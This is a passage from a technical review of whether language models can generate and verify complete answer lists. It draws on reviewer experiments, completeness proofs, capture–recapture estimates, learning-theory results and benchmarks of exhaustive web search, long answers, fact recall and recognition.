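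Additions like these can make a list worse. If a meaning has five synonyms and the draft contains three of them and no wrong words, its F1 is 0.75. Adding 0.75 correct words and 5.46 wrong ones lowers F1 to 0.53, even if the model deletes nothing. Some of the words counted as wrong were probably synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the true loss would be smaller.

The removal figures also need a correction for false alarms. Each clean list had three to eight words, all correct according to WordNet, yet the 7B model named about two per list for removal, or at least a quarter of the words, assuming it named only words on the list. A model that flags this many correct words will catch many planted errors by chance, so its 71% overstates how well it can tell right words from wrong ones. It would also remove many correct answers from any list it reviewed.

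### GPT-5.1 as the reviewer

Synonyms are a hard test because the reviewer may not know which words count. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the word puzzles, where the reviewer could see all fifteen candidates and the rule concerned spelling. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both tasks and subtracted its false alarms on clean lists. The puzzle results come from the 114 lists with at least four qualifying words.

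| Task and type of error | Planted errors found | Clean lists with the same kind of edit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, wrong entry | 94% | 64% | +30 |
| Word puzzles, missing entry | 64% | 54% | +9 |
| Synonyms, wrong entry | 86% | 65% | +20 |
| Synonyms, missing entry | 57% | 84% | −27 |

Before the subtraction, GPT-5.1 looks much more balanced than the Qwen models in detecting wrong and missing entries. After the subtraction, it still detects wrong entries, but its result for missing entries could be due to chance on the word puzzles (95% confidence interval −1 to +20 points) and is clearly negative on synonyms.

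A negative score does not mean GPT-5.1 was worse than guessing at finding the missing synonyms. To get credit for an omission, it had to name the missing word, whereas the false-alarm figure appears to count any addition to a clean list. A reviewer that named the missing word half the time but also added a wrong word to every list would score −50 points. Naming 57% of the missing synonyms is an achievement, since any word in the language is a candidate.

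An addition from GPT-5.1 is poor evidence that a list was incomplete, because it also added synonyms to 84% of the clean lists. If half of all lists were incomplete, an addition would raise the chance that a list was incomplete only from 50% to 54%, even if GPT-5.1 added something to every incomplete list.

The errors on the word puzzles are more surprising. GPT-5.1 marked entries for removal in 64% of the clean lists, where every entry satisfied a simple spelling rule, even though its F1 was 0.93 when it classified such words one at a time without reasoning. Prompting it to critique and repair a list may have made unnecessary edits more likely.

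Chen and colleagues did not try telling the reviewer how many answers there should be, giving it a checklist of categories to cover, or using several independent reviewers. Knowing the number of correct options helped a lot on SATA-BENCH, so telling the reviewer the number might narrow the difference here too.

### Missing answers in school tests

Chen and colleagues first noticed the problem while running a service that generated test questions for schools. Ten language models wrote questions for 755 curriculum standards, and a commercial AI grader assessed 43,227 of the questions. Each fill-in-the-blank question needed an answer key listing every acceptable answer.

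Among 2,586 failures on open-format questions, the grader attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in the key. Together, these errors account for about 13% of the failures. Missing answers were more common than wrong ones for all ten models.

The service had already reviewed each key before grading. From one round of review to the next, the number of wrong answers fell while the number of omissions rose. Deleting only wrong answers would have left the omissions unchanged, so the rise suggests that the review also deleted correct answers. Because grading came after review, the ten-to-one ratio describes only the reviewed keys. The models' first drafts may have contained many more wrong answers, as their lists did on the word puzzles.

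The grader's fail verdicts were unstable. When it assessed the same fill-in questions again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, compared with 41–42% on multiple-choice and multi-select questions. It repeated about 96% of its passes on fill-in questions. The verdicts weren't random, since a fill-in question that had failed the first time was nearly six times as likely to fail the second time as one that had passed. But because the grader repeated so few of its fail verdicts, the reasons it gave for them are doubtful too.

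Fill-in questions also passed less often than the other formats, at 96.5% compared with about 99%. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues compared questions of equal difficulty, and it appeared in all twelve school grades. They could not match the questions by subject, the model that wrote them or the number of possible answers. These comparisons cover only pass rates, so they can't be used to check the ratio of omissions to wrong answers.

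Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as evidence of direction only. They suggest that people who cannot see the grader's diagnosis should reclassify 50 to 100 of the failures. Until someone does this, the planted-error experiment is better evidence about review, because its researchers knew which answers were missing.

### Ways to show that a list is complete

The argument about sets A and B holds only if the reviewer has no information beyond the judge's answers. Three common kinds of additional information can rule out the extra possibilities.

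A program can check a list for missing answers by testing every possible candidate, if there are few enough to test. For example, a stock exchange publishes a register of its listed companies, so a program can apply a rule about share prices to each one. If the list includes every company that passes, it is complete for that exchange, as long as the register is complete and the data are correct.

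When a language model is the judge, checking every candidate no longer proves that the list is complete, because the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one correct answer grows with the number of correct answers. A model that accepts each correct candidate 98% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 13% chance of accepting all members of a set of 100.

**Excluding solutions until none remain.** A constraint solver takes a set of conditions and either finds a solution or proves that there isn't one. To find every solution, we run it repeatedly, each time adding a condition that excludes the solution it just found, until it proves that none remain.

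Suppose we want every set of three different digits from 1 to 9 that add up to 8. The solver might first return {1, 2, 5}. We add a condition that excludes this set, and it returns {1, 3, 4}. We exclude that too, and the solver reports that there are no other sets. We can confirm this by hand. The smallest digit must be 1, because 2 + 3 + 4 is already 9, and the only ways to make the remaining 7 from two different digits above 1 are 2 + 5 and 3 + 4.

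The last run proves the list is complete if the solver reports that no solution remains. If the solver runs out of time first, the list may still be missing solutions. For large problems, this final proof can take far longer than finding any of the solutions. Many solvers can write out the proof so that a separate program can check it.

A solver's proof applies only to the conditions given to the solver, so those conditions need testing on known answers, as does a program written from a rule. The method is also impractical when there are millions of solutions, because it needs a separate run for each one.

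If you know how many correct answers there are, you can count the ones in a list to see whether any are missing. Germany has nine neighbours, so a list of seven correct ones is missing two. The count doesn't identify those two, so they still have to be found. A list of nine different correct answers is complete.

Having the expected number of entries shows that a list is complete only if the entries are all valid and distinct. For example, Germany has nine neighbors, but a list of nine countries could include Hungary and omit Luxembourg, or include both "Czechia" and "Czech Republic" and omit Switzerland.

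The number of correct answers may come from a reference work or a formula. For instance, five people can form ten pairs, so a list of ten distinct pairs is complete. Chen and colleagues argue that this number is unavailable when we are trying to discover the acceptable set. That is often true, but official statistics frequently give a total without naming the items. An agent searching the web may have no such total, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

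### Estimating what is missing from the overlap

When we can't prove that a list is complete, we can sometimes estimate how many answers are missing by comparing it with a second, independent list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

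Suppose one search finds 40 correct answers and another finds 30, with 24 answers on both lists. The second search found 24 of the 40 answers on the first list, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the answers, its 30 answers are 60% of the total, which is therefore about 50. In general,

estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number shared

= 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different answers, so about four are missing. The estimate is uncertain because the lists are short. Its standard error is about 2.7, so between zero and about nine answers could plausibly be missing.

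The calculation assumes that an answer's presence on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. Two samples from the same language model usually violate this assumption because the model repeatedly produces familiar answers. The lists then overlap too much, so the estimated total is too low.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 correct answers. A model names each of 50 familiar ones with a probability of 80% per sample, and each of 50 obscure ones with a probability of 10%. On average, a sample contains 45 correct answers, and two samples share 32.5. The formula gives

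45 × 45 / 32.5 ≈ 62.

The samples together contain 57.5 different answers on average. More than 42 are missing, but we would estimate about five. If a model produces the same list twice, the estimate is zero, however many answers it has left out.

Comparing lists from different sources is safer than comparing repeated samples. One list might come from a model's memory and another from a search of official records, though both may still favour well-known answers. A specialist can also write down a few dozen correct answers without seeing the model's list. If the model found 24 of the specialist's 30, its recall is about 80%, provided the specialist's answers are typical of the whole set.

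The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers mainly Europe and the other mainly Asia, the lists will share few answers even if each is nearly complete for its own region. The same happens if we ask a model for a second list of answers not on the first.

Duplicates have a similar effect. If four of the 24 shared answers have different names on the two lists and we fail to match them, the overlap appears to be 20. The estimated total then rises from 50 to 60, and the estimated number of missing answers rises from four to ten. Wrong answers also distort the estimate, so the verifier should check both lists first. But if the verifier always rejects a certain correct answer, that answer will be on neither list and the estimate cannot account for it.

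### Learning a whole set from examples

Learning theorists study when a generator could produce a complete and valid set after seeing only examples of correct answers. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the current version of this problem in 2024 as "language generation in the limit". A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, so it can represent an infinite set of acceptable answers.

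The generator is given a collection of possible sets, one of which is the true set. An opponent shows it members of the true set one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show every member. After each example, the generator outputs strings it has not been shown. It succeeds "in the limit" if its output is correct from some point onwards.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that valid generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose sets we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their generator eventually avoids all mistakes by drawing its answers from an ever smaller part of the true set.

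Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, give a simple example of why valid answers are easy to find. The possible sets are the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set containing that integer and every larger one. After seeing 5, 9 and 7, a generator can safely propose 10, because every possible set that contains 9 also contains 10.

Producing the whole set is harder. The generator could propose every integer from the smallest example seen so far upwards. If the true set is every integer from −3 upwards, −3 eventually appears and the output is exactly right from then on. But if the true set is all the integers, smaller examples keep appearing, and at every stage the output omits infinitely many correct answers.

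No other strategy succeeds for every set in this collection. An opponent can show integers from 0 upwards until the generator proposes exactly the unseen integers in that range. The generator must do this eventually, because the true set may be the integers from 0 upwards. The opponent then shows −1 and continues with integers from −1 upwards until the generator proposes exactly the unseen integers in this larger set, then moves on to −2, and so on. The opponent eventually shows every integer, so the true set is all the integers, yet the generator keeps proposing sets that each leave out infinitely many of them.

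Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator can produce exactly the unseen members of the true set, in the limit, only if it could also identify that set from the examples. Dana Angluin discovered the condition that determines when such identification is possible. Each possible set must have a finite group of members that are not all in any smaller possible set within that set. The set of all integers has no such group if the possible sets also include, for each integer, the set of all integers from that one upward. Any finite group of integers also belongs to the set that starts at the group's smallest member.

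Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of answers makes the task easier for some collections, but not for this one. At each stage of the opponent's strategy, the generator is missing infinitely many negative numbers.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, proved a similar result for random examples. It covered generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including systems that write one token at a time, as language models do. For certain collections of sets, the result rules out a method that works for every set in the collection using correct examples alone. A language model could still answer a particular question completely.

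A less demanding goal is to produce a fixed share of the true set. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that a generator can produce half of the true set for every countable collection, and that no higher share is possible in general. This is because answers the opponent shows first don't count toward the generator's share, and they may make up half of the set.

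Accepting more errors doesn't always bring more correct answers. Panigrahi and colleagues construct uncountable collections of sets for which no generator working from examples can cover more than a chosen share of the correct answers, such as 10%, however often it is allowed to be wrong.

### What a verifier adds

Wrong answers, if labelled as such, remove the main obstacle to producing a complete and valid set. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for any countable collection of possible sets, a generator can produce the whole target set without errors if it sees labelled examples from both inside and outside it.

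The generator can number the possible sets and always choose the first one that agrees with every label so far. Only finitely many sets come before the true one, and each differs from it on some string. When that string's label appears, the generator discards the set. Eventually it reaches the true set and keeps it, because the true set agrees with every label.

A perfect membership judge can supply these labels, because the generator can query every string in turn. This is consistent with the result that such a judge cannot certify completeness. The generator can reach the true set, but no one can confirm that it has, because no one can rule out that another label will prove its current choice wrong. The convergence proof by Avestimehr and colleagues has the same limitation. It guarantees that a search will eventually find everything, but not that anyone will know when it has.

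Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, study a verifier that checks only part of what we want. Their example is a system that generates mathematics and uses a proof checker. The checker can determine whether a statement has a valid proof, but not whether mathematicians would find the statement valuable. To illustrate the difference, they used a short script to generate and verify an equation that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

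Let F be the set of valid statements and H the set of valuable statements in F. The generator receives examples from H and can use the checker to test whether any given statement belongs to F. It achieves "sound coverage" if its output eventually includes every unseen member of H and nothing outside F.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the checker always makes this possible. The generator outputs every member of F that it has not yet seen. Since H lies inside F, this includes everything valuable, and the checker ensures that nothing is false. But the output also contains every valid but worthless statement, and there may be infinitely many of these.

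The theorem also gives a collection for which no generator can achieve sound coverage without the checker. The proof uses a chain of growing sets, similar to sets of integers with lower and lower starting points. To cover the largest set, a generator must produce statements that would be false if one of the smaller sets were the true one, and it can never tell from the examples which set is true. With the checker, it can find out which statements are valid.

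However, the checker cannot distinguish valuable statements from worthless ones. If two possible sets of valuable statements lie within the same F, the checker gives the same answers whichever set is the true one, so only the examples can tell them apart. Li and colleagues prove that producing exactly the valuable statements therefore requires the possible sets within each F to meet Angluin's condition, just as it would without a checker.

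The same problem can arise whenever a verifier tests a broader condition than the one in the question. If the question is about semiconductor companies but a program checks only that a company is on an official register, the list of everything it accepts would also include restaurants and banks.

A generator can produce its output gradually. Li and colleagues also analyse a case with two possible sets of valuable statements, one inside the other. All the examples come from the smaller set, which makes up a share α of the larger one. To cover the larger set, the generator must propose statements outside the smaller one, but these are all worthless if the smaller set is the true one.

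In this case, a generator that always produces only finitely many worthless statements can guarantee covering at most α/2 of the larger set. A generator allowed to produce infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, these figures are 10% and 90%. The 10% that the second generator misses consists of examples the opponent showed before the generator could propose them.

The worthless statements can become increasingly rare. It is enough for about √N of the first N outputs to be worthless, or 1,000 in the first million. But this also delays the valuable statements, because at that rate the generator takes about a million outputs to try 1,000 statements outside the smaller set. Coverage in this theory includes everything the generator will ever produce, so we can't infer from a guarantee of 90% how much it will have found by any particular time.

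## Tasks on which verification pipelines break down

A generator and a verifier can still return a poor answer set on several tasks, and which step fails depends on the task. One such task is exhaustive search. An agent looking for every semiconductor company that meets some condition can always open another web page, and it gets no signal when there are no more companies to find.

### Exhaustive web search

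Gupta and colleagues built DeepSearchQA to test this kind of search. Expert annotators wrote its questions, which cover 17 fields, and tied them to dates or fixed sources so that the answers would not change. One question requires a list of every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the annotator's answer. Any disagreement led to a further review, which could correct the answer or remove an ambiguous question.

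To score an agent's answer, a judge model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) checks whether each item matches one in the reference set. The table shows selected results. The "partly correct" column is what remains after the other three classes.

| System | Exactly right | All answers plus extras | Partly correct | No correct answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 0.82 |
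| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 0.77 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 0.66 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% | 0.40 |

A perfect verifier could raise the Gemini agent's share of exactly correct answer sets from 66.1% to 76.4% by deleting incorrect answers. The remaining replies are each missing at least one correct answer, so deletion cannot fix them.

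Some searches end too early. For a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, said it could not open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent could not open the file either, but it kept searching and got part of the answer. In another case, GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in a certain library collection, excluding those who had held a particular professorship. It found the names but did not apply the exclusion. This looks more like an error in judging which names belonged in the answer than a failure to stop correctly, which is what Gupta and colleagues call it. A separate verifier might have caught the error.

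Unmerged duplicates were also common. A verifier can't catch these if it judges one candidate at a time. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many there were.

Repeated sampling also raised the share of exactly right sets from 67.2% with one sample to 85.7% with eight. If the 85.7% includes every task where at least one of the eight sets is right, a working system would still have to identify the right set.

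These scores date from January 2026, and the developers of the tested models have since released newer ones. The kinds of failure are therefore a better guide to what may go wrong today than the percentages are.

### Incomplete reference lists

A benchmark can score completeness only if its creators found every answer. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, argue that this is nearly impossible when the answers are scattered across the web. They asked annotators whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that she had never hosted one, and another found a short series. A later, more systematic search found several series with many more episodes.

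An incomplete reference list can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a question has 100 correct answers, but the annotators found only 70. One agent finds 90 correct answers, 63 of them on the list. Another finds 65, all on the list. Neither gives a wrong answer, but scoring against the list ranks the second agent higher because it matches 65 listed answers rather than 63.

| Agent | Correct answers found | Of these, on the list | Measured F1 | True F1 |
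|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90 | 63 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Conventional | 65 | 65 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The scoring counts the thorough agent's 27 discoveries as errors and would penalize any verifier that accepted them. Tuning a verifier on this list would therefore train it to reject correct answers that the list omits. The same flaw limits the WordNet comparison on synonyms.

Wu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. The QAMPARI results give some indication, since most of the supposedly wrong answers that researchers examined were not clearly wrong, although differences in wording explained some of them. Using several annotators may not solve the problem either. As Wu and colleagues point out, people without specialist knowledge tend to miss the same things, so agreement between them is weak evidence of completeness. DeepSearchQA reduces this risk by tying its questions to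 fixed sources, many of which publish complete tables.

### Hiding one item in a large collection

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, VERITAS, does not need a complete reference list. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text produces a seemingly unrelated code, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the code.

One task gives a code computed from the name of a model that Google has published on Hugging Face, and asks for the name. A search engine can't find the name from the code, so the agent has to collect the names of Google's models, compute the code for each one, and look for a match. The person who writes the task needs to know only the answer, here "google/multiberts-seed_17", but the agent has to search as if it were listing the whole collection.

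If k hidden items are scattered at random among N, an agent that checks the items one at a time finds the last hidden one after (N + 1)k/(k + 1) checks on average. With 200 items, that is about 100 checks when one is hidden and 161 when four are. An agent that examines T of the N items finds all k with probability roughly (T/N)^k. At 75% coverage, its chance is 75% with one hidden item but only about 32% with four.

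Wu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro. Its success rate fell from 43.0% with one hidden item to 32.6% with two and 22.1% with sixteen. It was also 22.1% when they asked for the full collection. If every run covered the same share of the collection, the formula would turn a 43% chance of finding one item into an 18% chance of finding two, but the measured rate was 32.6%. Some runs seem to have covered the whole collection and others little of it.

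The main experiment used harder tasks. At the medium level, the hidden item comes from one of seven collections. At the hardest level, the agent must also look up a detail of each item, such as the first line of a song. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts, with the share of tasks solved at least once in brackets.

| Model | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% (47.5%) | 20.0% (20.0%) |
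| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% (30.0%) | 3.3% (6.7%) |
| Best of seven other models | 6.2% (17.9%) | 2.6% (3.6%) |

One line of code can check a candidate exactly, so a better verifier would barely change these scores. The agents failed mainly at collecting candidates, even though GPT-5 made more than 100 page visits per attempt at the medium level.

VERITAS is less informative about deciding when to stop. Its agents can use a matching code to confirm that they have found the hidden item, and the lack of a match to detect that something is missing. A real request for a complete list offers neither signal. Wu and colleagues also allowed each agent to run code only once, so it could not search, check and search again. An agent can also find the right song and still fail, because the check is exact and different punctuation in the title produces a different code.

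### Omissions in long answers

Many systems check a long answer by splitting it into claims and looking up each one. This can expose false claims, but an answer that omits half of what matters will pass if the rest is true.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) measures such omissions with Gamut, a benchmark of 1,813 questions, each paired with a photograph usually taken with smart glasses. For example, a person might look at a plate of jollof rice and ask what it is and how to make it. For each question, a language model researched and drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and people revised it. The final checklists average about 15 items.

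The checklists allow for interchangeable answers. If seven traditional dishes use an ingredient, an important check might be whether the answer names at least two of them. Naming more earns further credit at a lower weight, and a dish outside the seven has no effect. This avoids penalising a correct dish missing from the list, but it also means that these checks don't penalise a wrong one.

The judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, omits or contradicts each item. If the numbers of these verdicts are M, P, S and C, the score for a group of equally important items is

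score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer that meets six items, partly meets one, omits two and contradicts one scores 4.5/11, or 0.41. Omitting the contradicted item instead would raise the score to 6.5/10, or 0.65. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to essential items, 30% to valuable ones and 10% to background.

| Model | Gamut score | Items omitted | Items contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
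| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Omissions far outnumber contradictions for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted half as many items as Claude Opus 4.6 but omitted more, so checking only for false claims would show the improvement and miss the additional omissions.

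Models omit some answers because they fail to recognise the object in the photograph. When the researchers named the object in the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, and the remaining shortfall is unrelated to vision.

When judging with a checklist, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by less than two points. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the checklists. If it overlooked a fact and the human reviewers did not add it, that fact would be missing whichever model did the judging. The judges' agreement therefore can't show that the checklists are complete, or that they don't favour Gemini's own answers.

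### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

When no source is available, the verifier must rely on memory, as the generator does. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how models gain and lose their ability to produce a fact and their ability to verify it. They invented 150 facts that no model could have already learned, such as "the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". They then trained eight open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. Throughout training, they asked each model to supply the answers and to judge proposed ones.

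Models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and for a time they could verify facts well above chance while producing almost none. The gap usually closed with further training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, whereas their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, ending higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

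A model may therefore recognise an answer that it no longer produces. This helps complete a set only if the answer enters the pool another way, such as through another model or a web search. The verification test was also fairly easy. The paper's appendix describes wrong candidates that paired an invented drug with a real disease, such as the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject this claim once it associates Hoibalbali with the invented disease. Choosing between several invented drugs for that disease would require more precise knowledge.

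### How much recognition adds in commercial models

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on S&P 500 share index closing values, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web covers the share index most thoroughly and the lottery least. For each record, they asked a model to produce the figure, to judge the correct figure, and to judge a slightly altered one. Altered closing values were within 2% of the true ones, and basketball scores were off by one to ten points.

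When coverage was very thin, models could neither produce the figures nor verify them reliably. With more coverage, they could verify figures that they often failed to produce, and with enough coverage they could do both. Models never fully reached this last stage on lottery numbers for any year.

The table averages results over the three kinds of record, with the models on their low reasoning setting. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated verification accuracy of a hypothetical model that judges correctly whenever it can produce the figure and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right.

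| Model | Figures produced | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Verification accuracy | Recall plus coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Verification accuracy is much higher than the share of figures produced, but luck alone could account for this gap, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly. The last two columns never differ by more than two points, so on average these models verify about as well as they would if they recognised only what they could recall.

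Verification has a real advantage on some facts that doesn't show in the averages. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced 50% of the scores. If it verified those correctly and tossed a coin for the rest, its verification accuracy would be 75%. In fact, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, then at these rates GPT-5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both about 10%, and neither about 18%, assuming independent errors.

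Filtering can therefore help with facts with moderate coverage, but it does little for obscure ones, where models accept correct and wrong candidates at similar rates. Some models declined to produce figures they were unsure of, but none declined to verify a figure. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a statement about lottery numbers from 2002 because it reasoned that statements in such prompts often match the real records.

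A second judge from another company offers limited protection against wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accepted the same 17.2% of the wrong basketball scores, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. They also accepted the same 40.2% of the wrong lottery numbers.

More reasoning also didn't make up for missing knowledge. Raising GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning setting from low to medium increased the share of correct figures it accepted from 71% to 91%, but it also increased the share of wrong figures it accepted from 46% to 57%. The share of figures the model could produce barely changed.

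### Outdated answers that still pass

Because facts change, Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers to their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to produce the new answers and almost entirely stopped producing the old ones, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new.

Filtering can leave a list worse than the model's original answer if the verifier accepts outdated entries. Suppose a share index has 30 members, and five companies recently replaced five others. A model that has learned about the change might list the current 30 correctly. If a web search then adds the five former members to the pool and the same model accepts all 35, precision falls from 1 to 0.86. A majority vote over several verdicts won't help if the model accepts the former members every time.

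If a list of companies and their chief executives gives two names for one company, at least one name probably needs checking. Entries in a list of index members don't conflict in this way, because one company's membership doesn't by itself exclude another's. A better safeguard than looking for conflicts is to include the date in the question and give the verifier a source from that date.

Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, because a drug can cure two diseases and the training sentences never said that the original facts had become false. Davidson and colleagues' clearest test of the problem in commercial models used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, because only one song holds a given position in a given week. They asked the models whether a song held a particular position in a particular week. The wrong candidate was either a random song from the top ten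 or the song that held that position up to five weeks earlier or later.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both less likely to reject songs from nearby weeks than random songs. The estimated odds of rejection were roughly 40% lower for each model, after controlling for the year and the number of weeks. The effect was greatest for songs from one week away. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later weeks, as one would expect if it had failed to update old answers, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted both about equally often. Confusion between similar facts therefore seems a better explanation than a failure to update, at least for Gemini.

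### When models produce better than they judge

Some researchers have found that models, compared with people, are weaker at judging outputs than at producing them. In 2023, Peter West and colleagues proposed the generative AI paradox, which holds that models can produce expert-like work without understanding it as a person would. They compared language and image models with people at producing outputs, choosing the right output from several options, and answering questions about an output. The models often matched or beat people at producing outputs, but people did better on the other two tasks, which tested understanding.

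In *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), Juhyun Oh and colleagues had four language models answer trivia questions and grade answers to them. The models were less accurate at grading than at answering, though a model sometimes correctly graded an answer to a question it could not answer itself.

Software testing is another case. A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with an expected one. The part that makes this comparison is called a test oracle, and it usually consists of statements called assertions. Suppose a shop gives a 10% discount on orders of $100 or more, but a programmer's mistake limits it to orders above $100. A correct assertion checks that a $100 order costs $90. A model that copies the faulty code's behaviour will write an assertion that it costs $100, and the faulty code will pass the test.

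*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that language models tended to write assertions that described what the code did instead of what it should do. Descriptive names for tests and variables helped. Models were better at writing valid assertions than at selecting them from a supplied set, and wrote at least one valid assertion for up to 97.34% of the test cases. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites recent evidence that models struggle to write useful oracles for complex specifications.

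Much of the apparent conflict with the judging advantage arises because West and colleagues compared models with people. A model could judge more accurately than it produces and still trail people by more at judging than at producing, so their result does not contradict the one from the word puzzles.

The assertion study counts generation as successful if a model produces one valid assertion, which is easier than producing a complete set. Selection, by contrast, may require correct decisions about several assertions. The models were also very good at discarding invalid assertions, so their weaker performance at selection suggests that they rejected too many valid ones. Filtering with such a judge could produce a set with high precision but low recall. GPT-4 made a similar error in its self-critique, when it rejected nearly every correct plan.

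Comparing raw percentages for naming answers and judging statements also favours judging, because a model that guesses will get about half of a balanced set of statements right but will rarely name the correct basketball score. In the commercial models' results above, this effect was large enough to account for almost all of judging's average advantage. It mattered less on the word puzzles, because the researchers scored both listing and judging by F1.

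These differences do not explain the trivia result. The questions there were factual, like those of Davidson and colleagues, and luck should have made grading easier. The models may have already known most of the answers, which would leave little room for an advantage in grading. Davidson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a study that found no gap between answering and grading on another set of factual questions. But this would make models equally good at both, and Oh and colleagues found that they were worse at grading. Their models date from 2023, so the result may not hold today.

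Results for the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 show no clear advantage either way after accounting for chance. They do show that a model can be bad at checking facts it has only partly learned. GPT-5.4 Mini rejected only 54% of wrong figures, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Near misses and categories without sharp boundaries

Judges that reject obviously wrong answers may still accept many near misses, because these fit the question except for a detail. For example, a song may have held the right chart position, but a week too early.

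The mix of wrong candidates can therefore greatly change a judge's results. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates, 2% of clearly wrong ones and 40% of near misses. Each pool below contains 20 correct candidates and 100 wrong ones.

| Pool | Clearly wrong | Near misses | Wrong ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a test | 90 | 10 | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| Proposed by a model | 10 | 90 | 36.2 | 0.33 |

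Models often propose near misses because they generate answers by association with the question. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that lists New Hampshire and Vermont as the states bordering Maine. Only New Hampshire borders Maine, but Vermont is close by. A random state such as Nevada would be easier to reject, but the model is less likely to propose it.

A map can show that Vermont is a wrong answer to a question about geography, whatever the judge believes. Other categories, such as sports, have no such clear boundary. Football is clearly a sport, but people disagree about chess. One judge might count any organised competition as a sport, while another requires physical effort. Both will score perfectly on a test made up of ball games and foods, but they would produce different lists from a pool that includes chess, poker and video games.

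A more knowledgeable judge can't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the question means. The person asking has to decide what it means, for example by stating that a sport requires physical effort and ruling on a few borderline cases. Even then, some candidates will remain doubtful. Gamut allows for this with a "partly meets" verdict, which gives half credit to an answer that is broadly correct but imprecise, such as one that names a plant's genus but not its species. A filter could similarly put doubtful candidates on a separate list for a person to review, instead of marking each one yes or no.

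When testing a judge, it helps to label near misses and borderline cases separately from clear errors. If the judge accepts many near misses, it probably needs a source or a more specific question. If people disagree about the borderline cases, the definition needs work before anyone can measure the judge's accuracy on them.

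## Letting a model write the tests, answer key or reward

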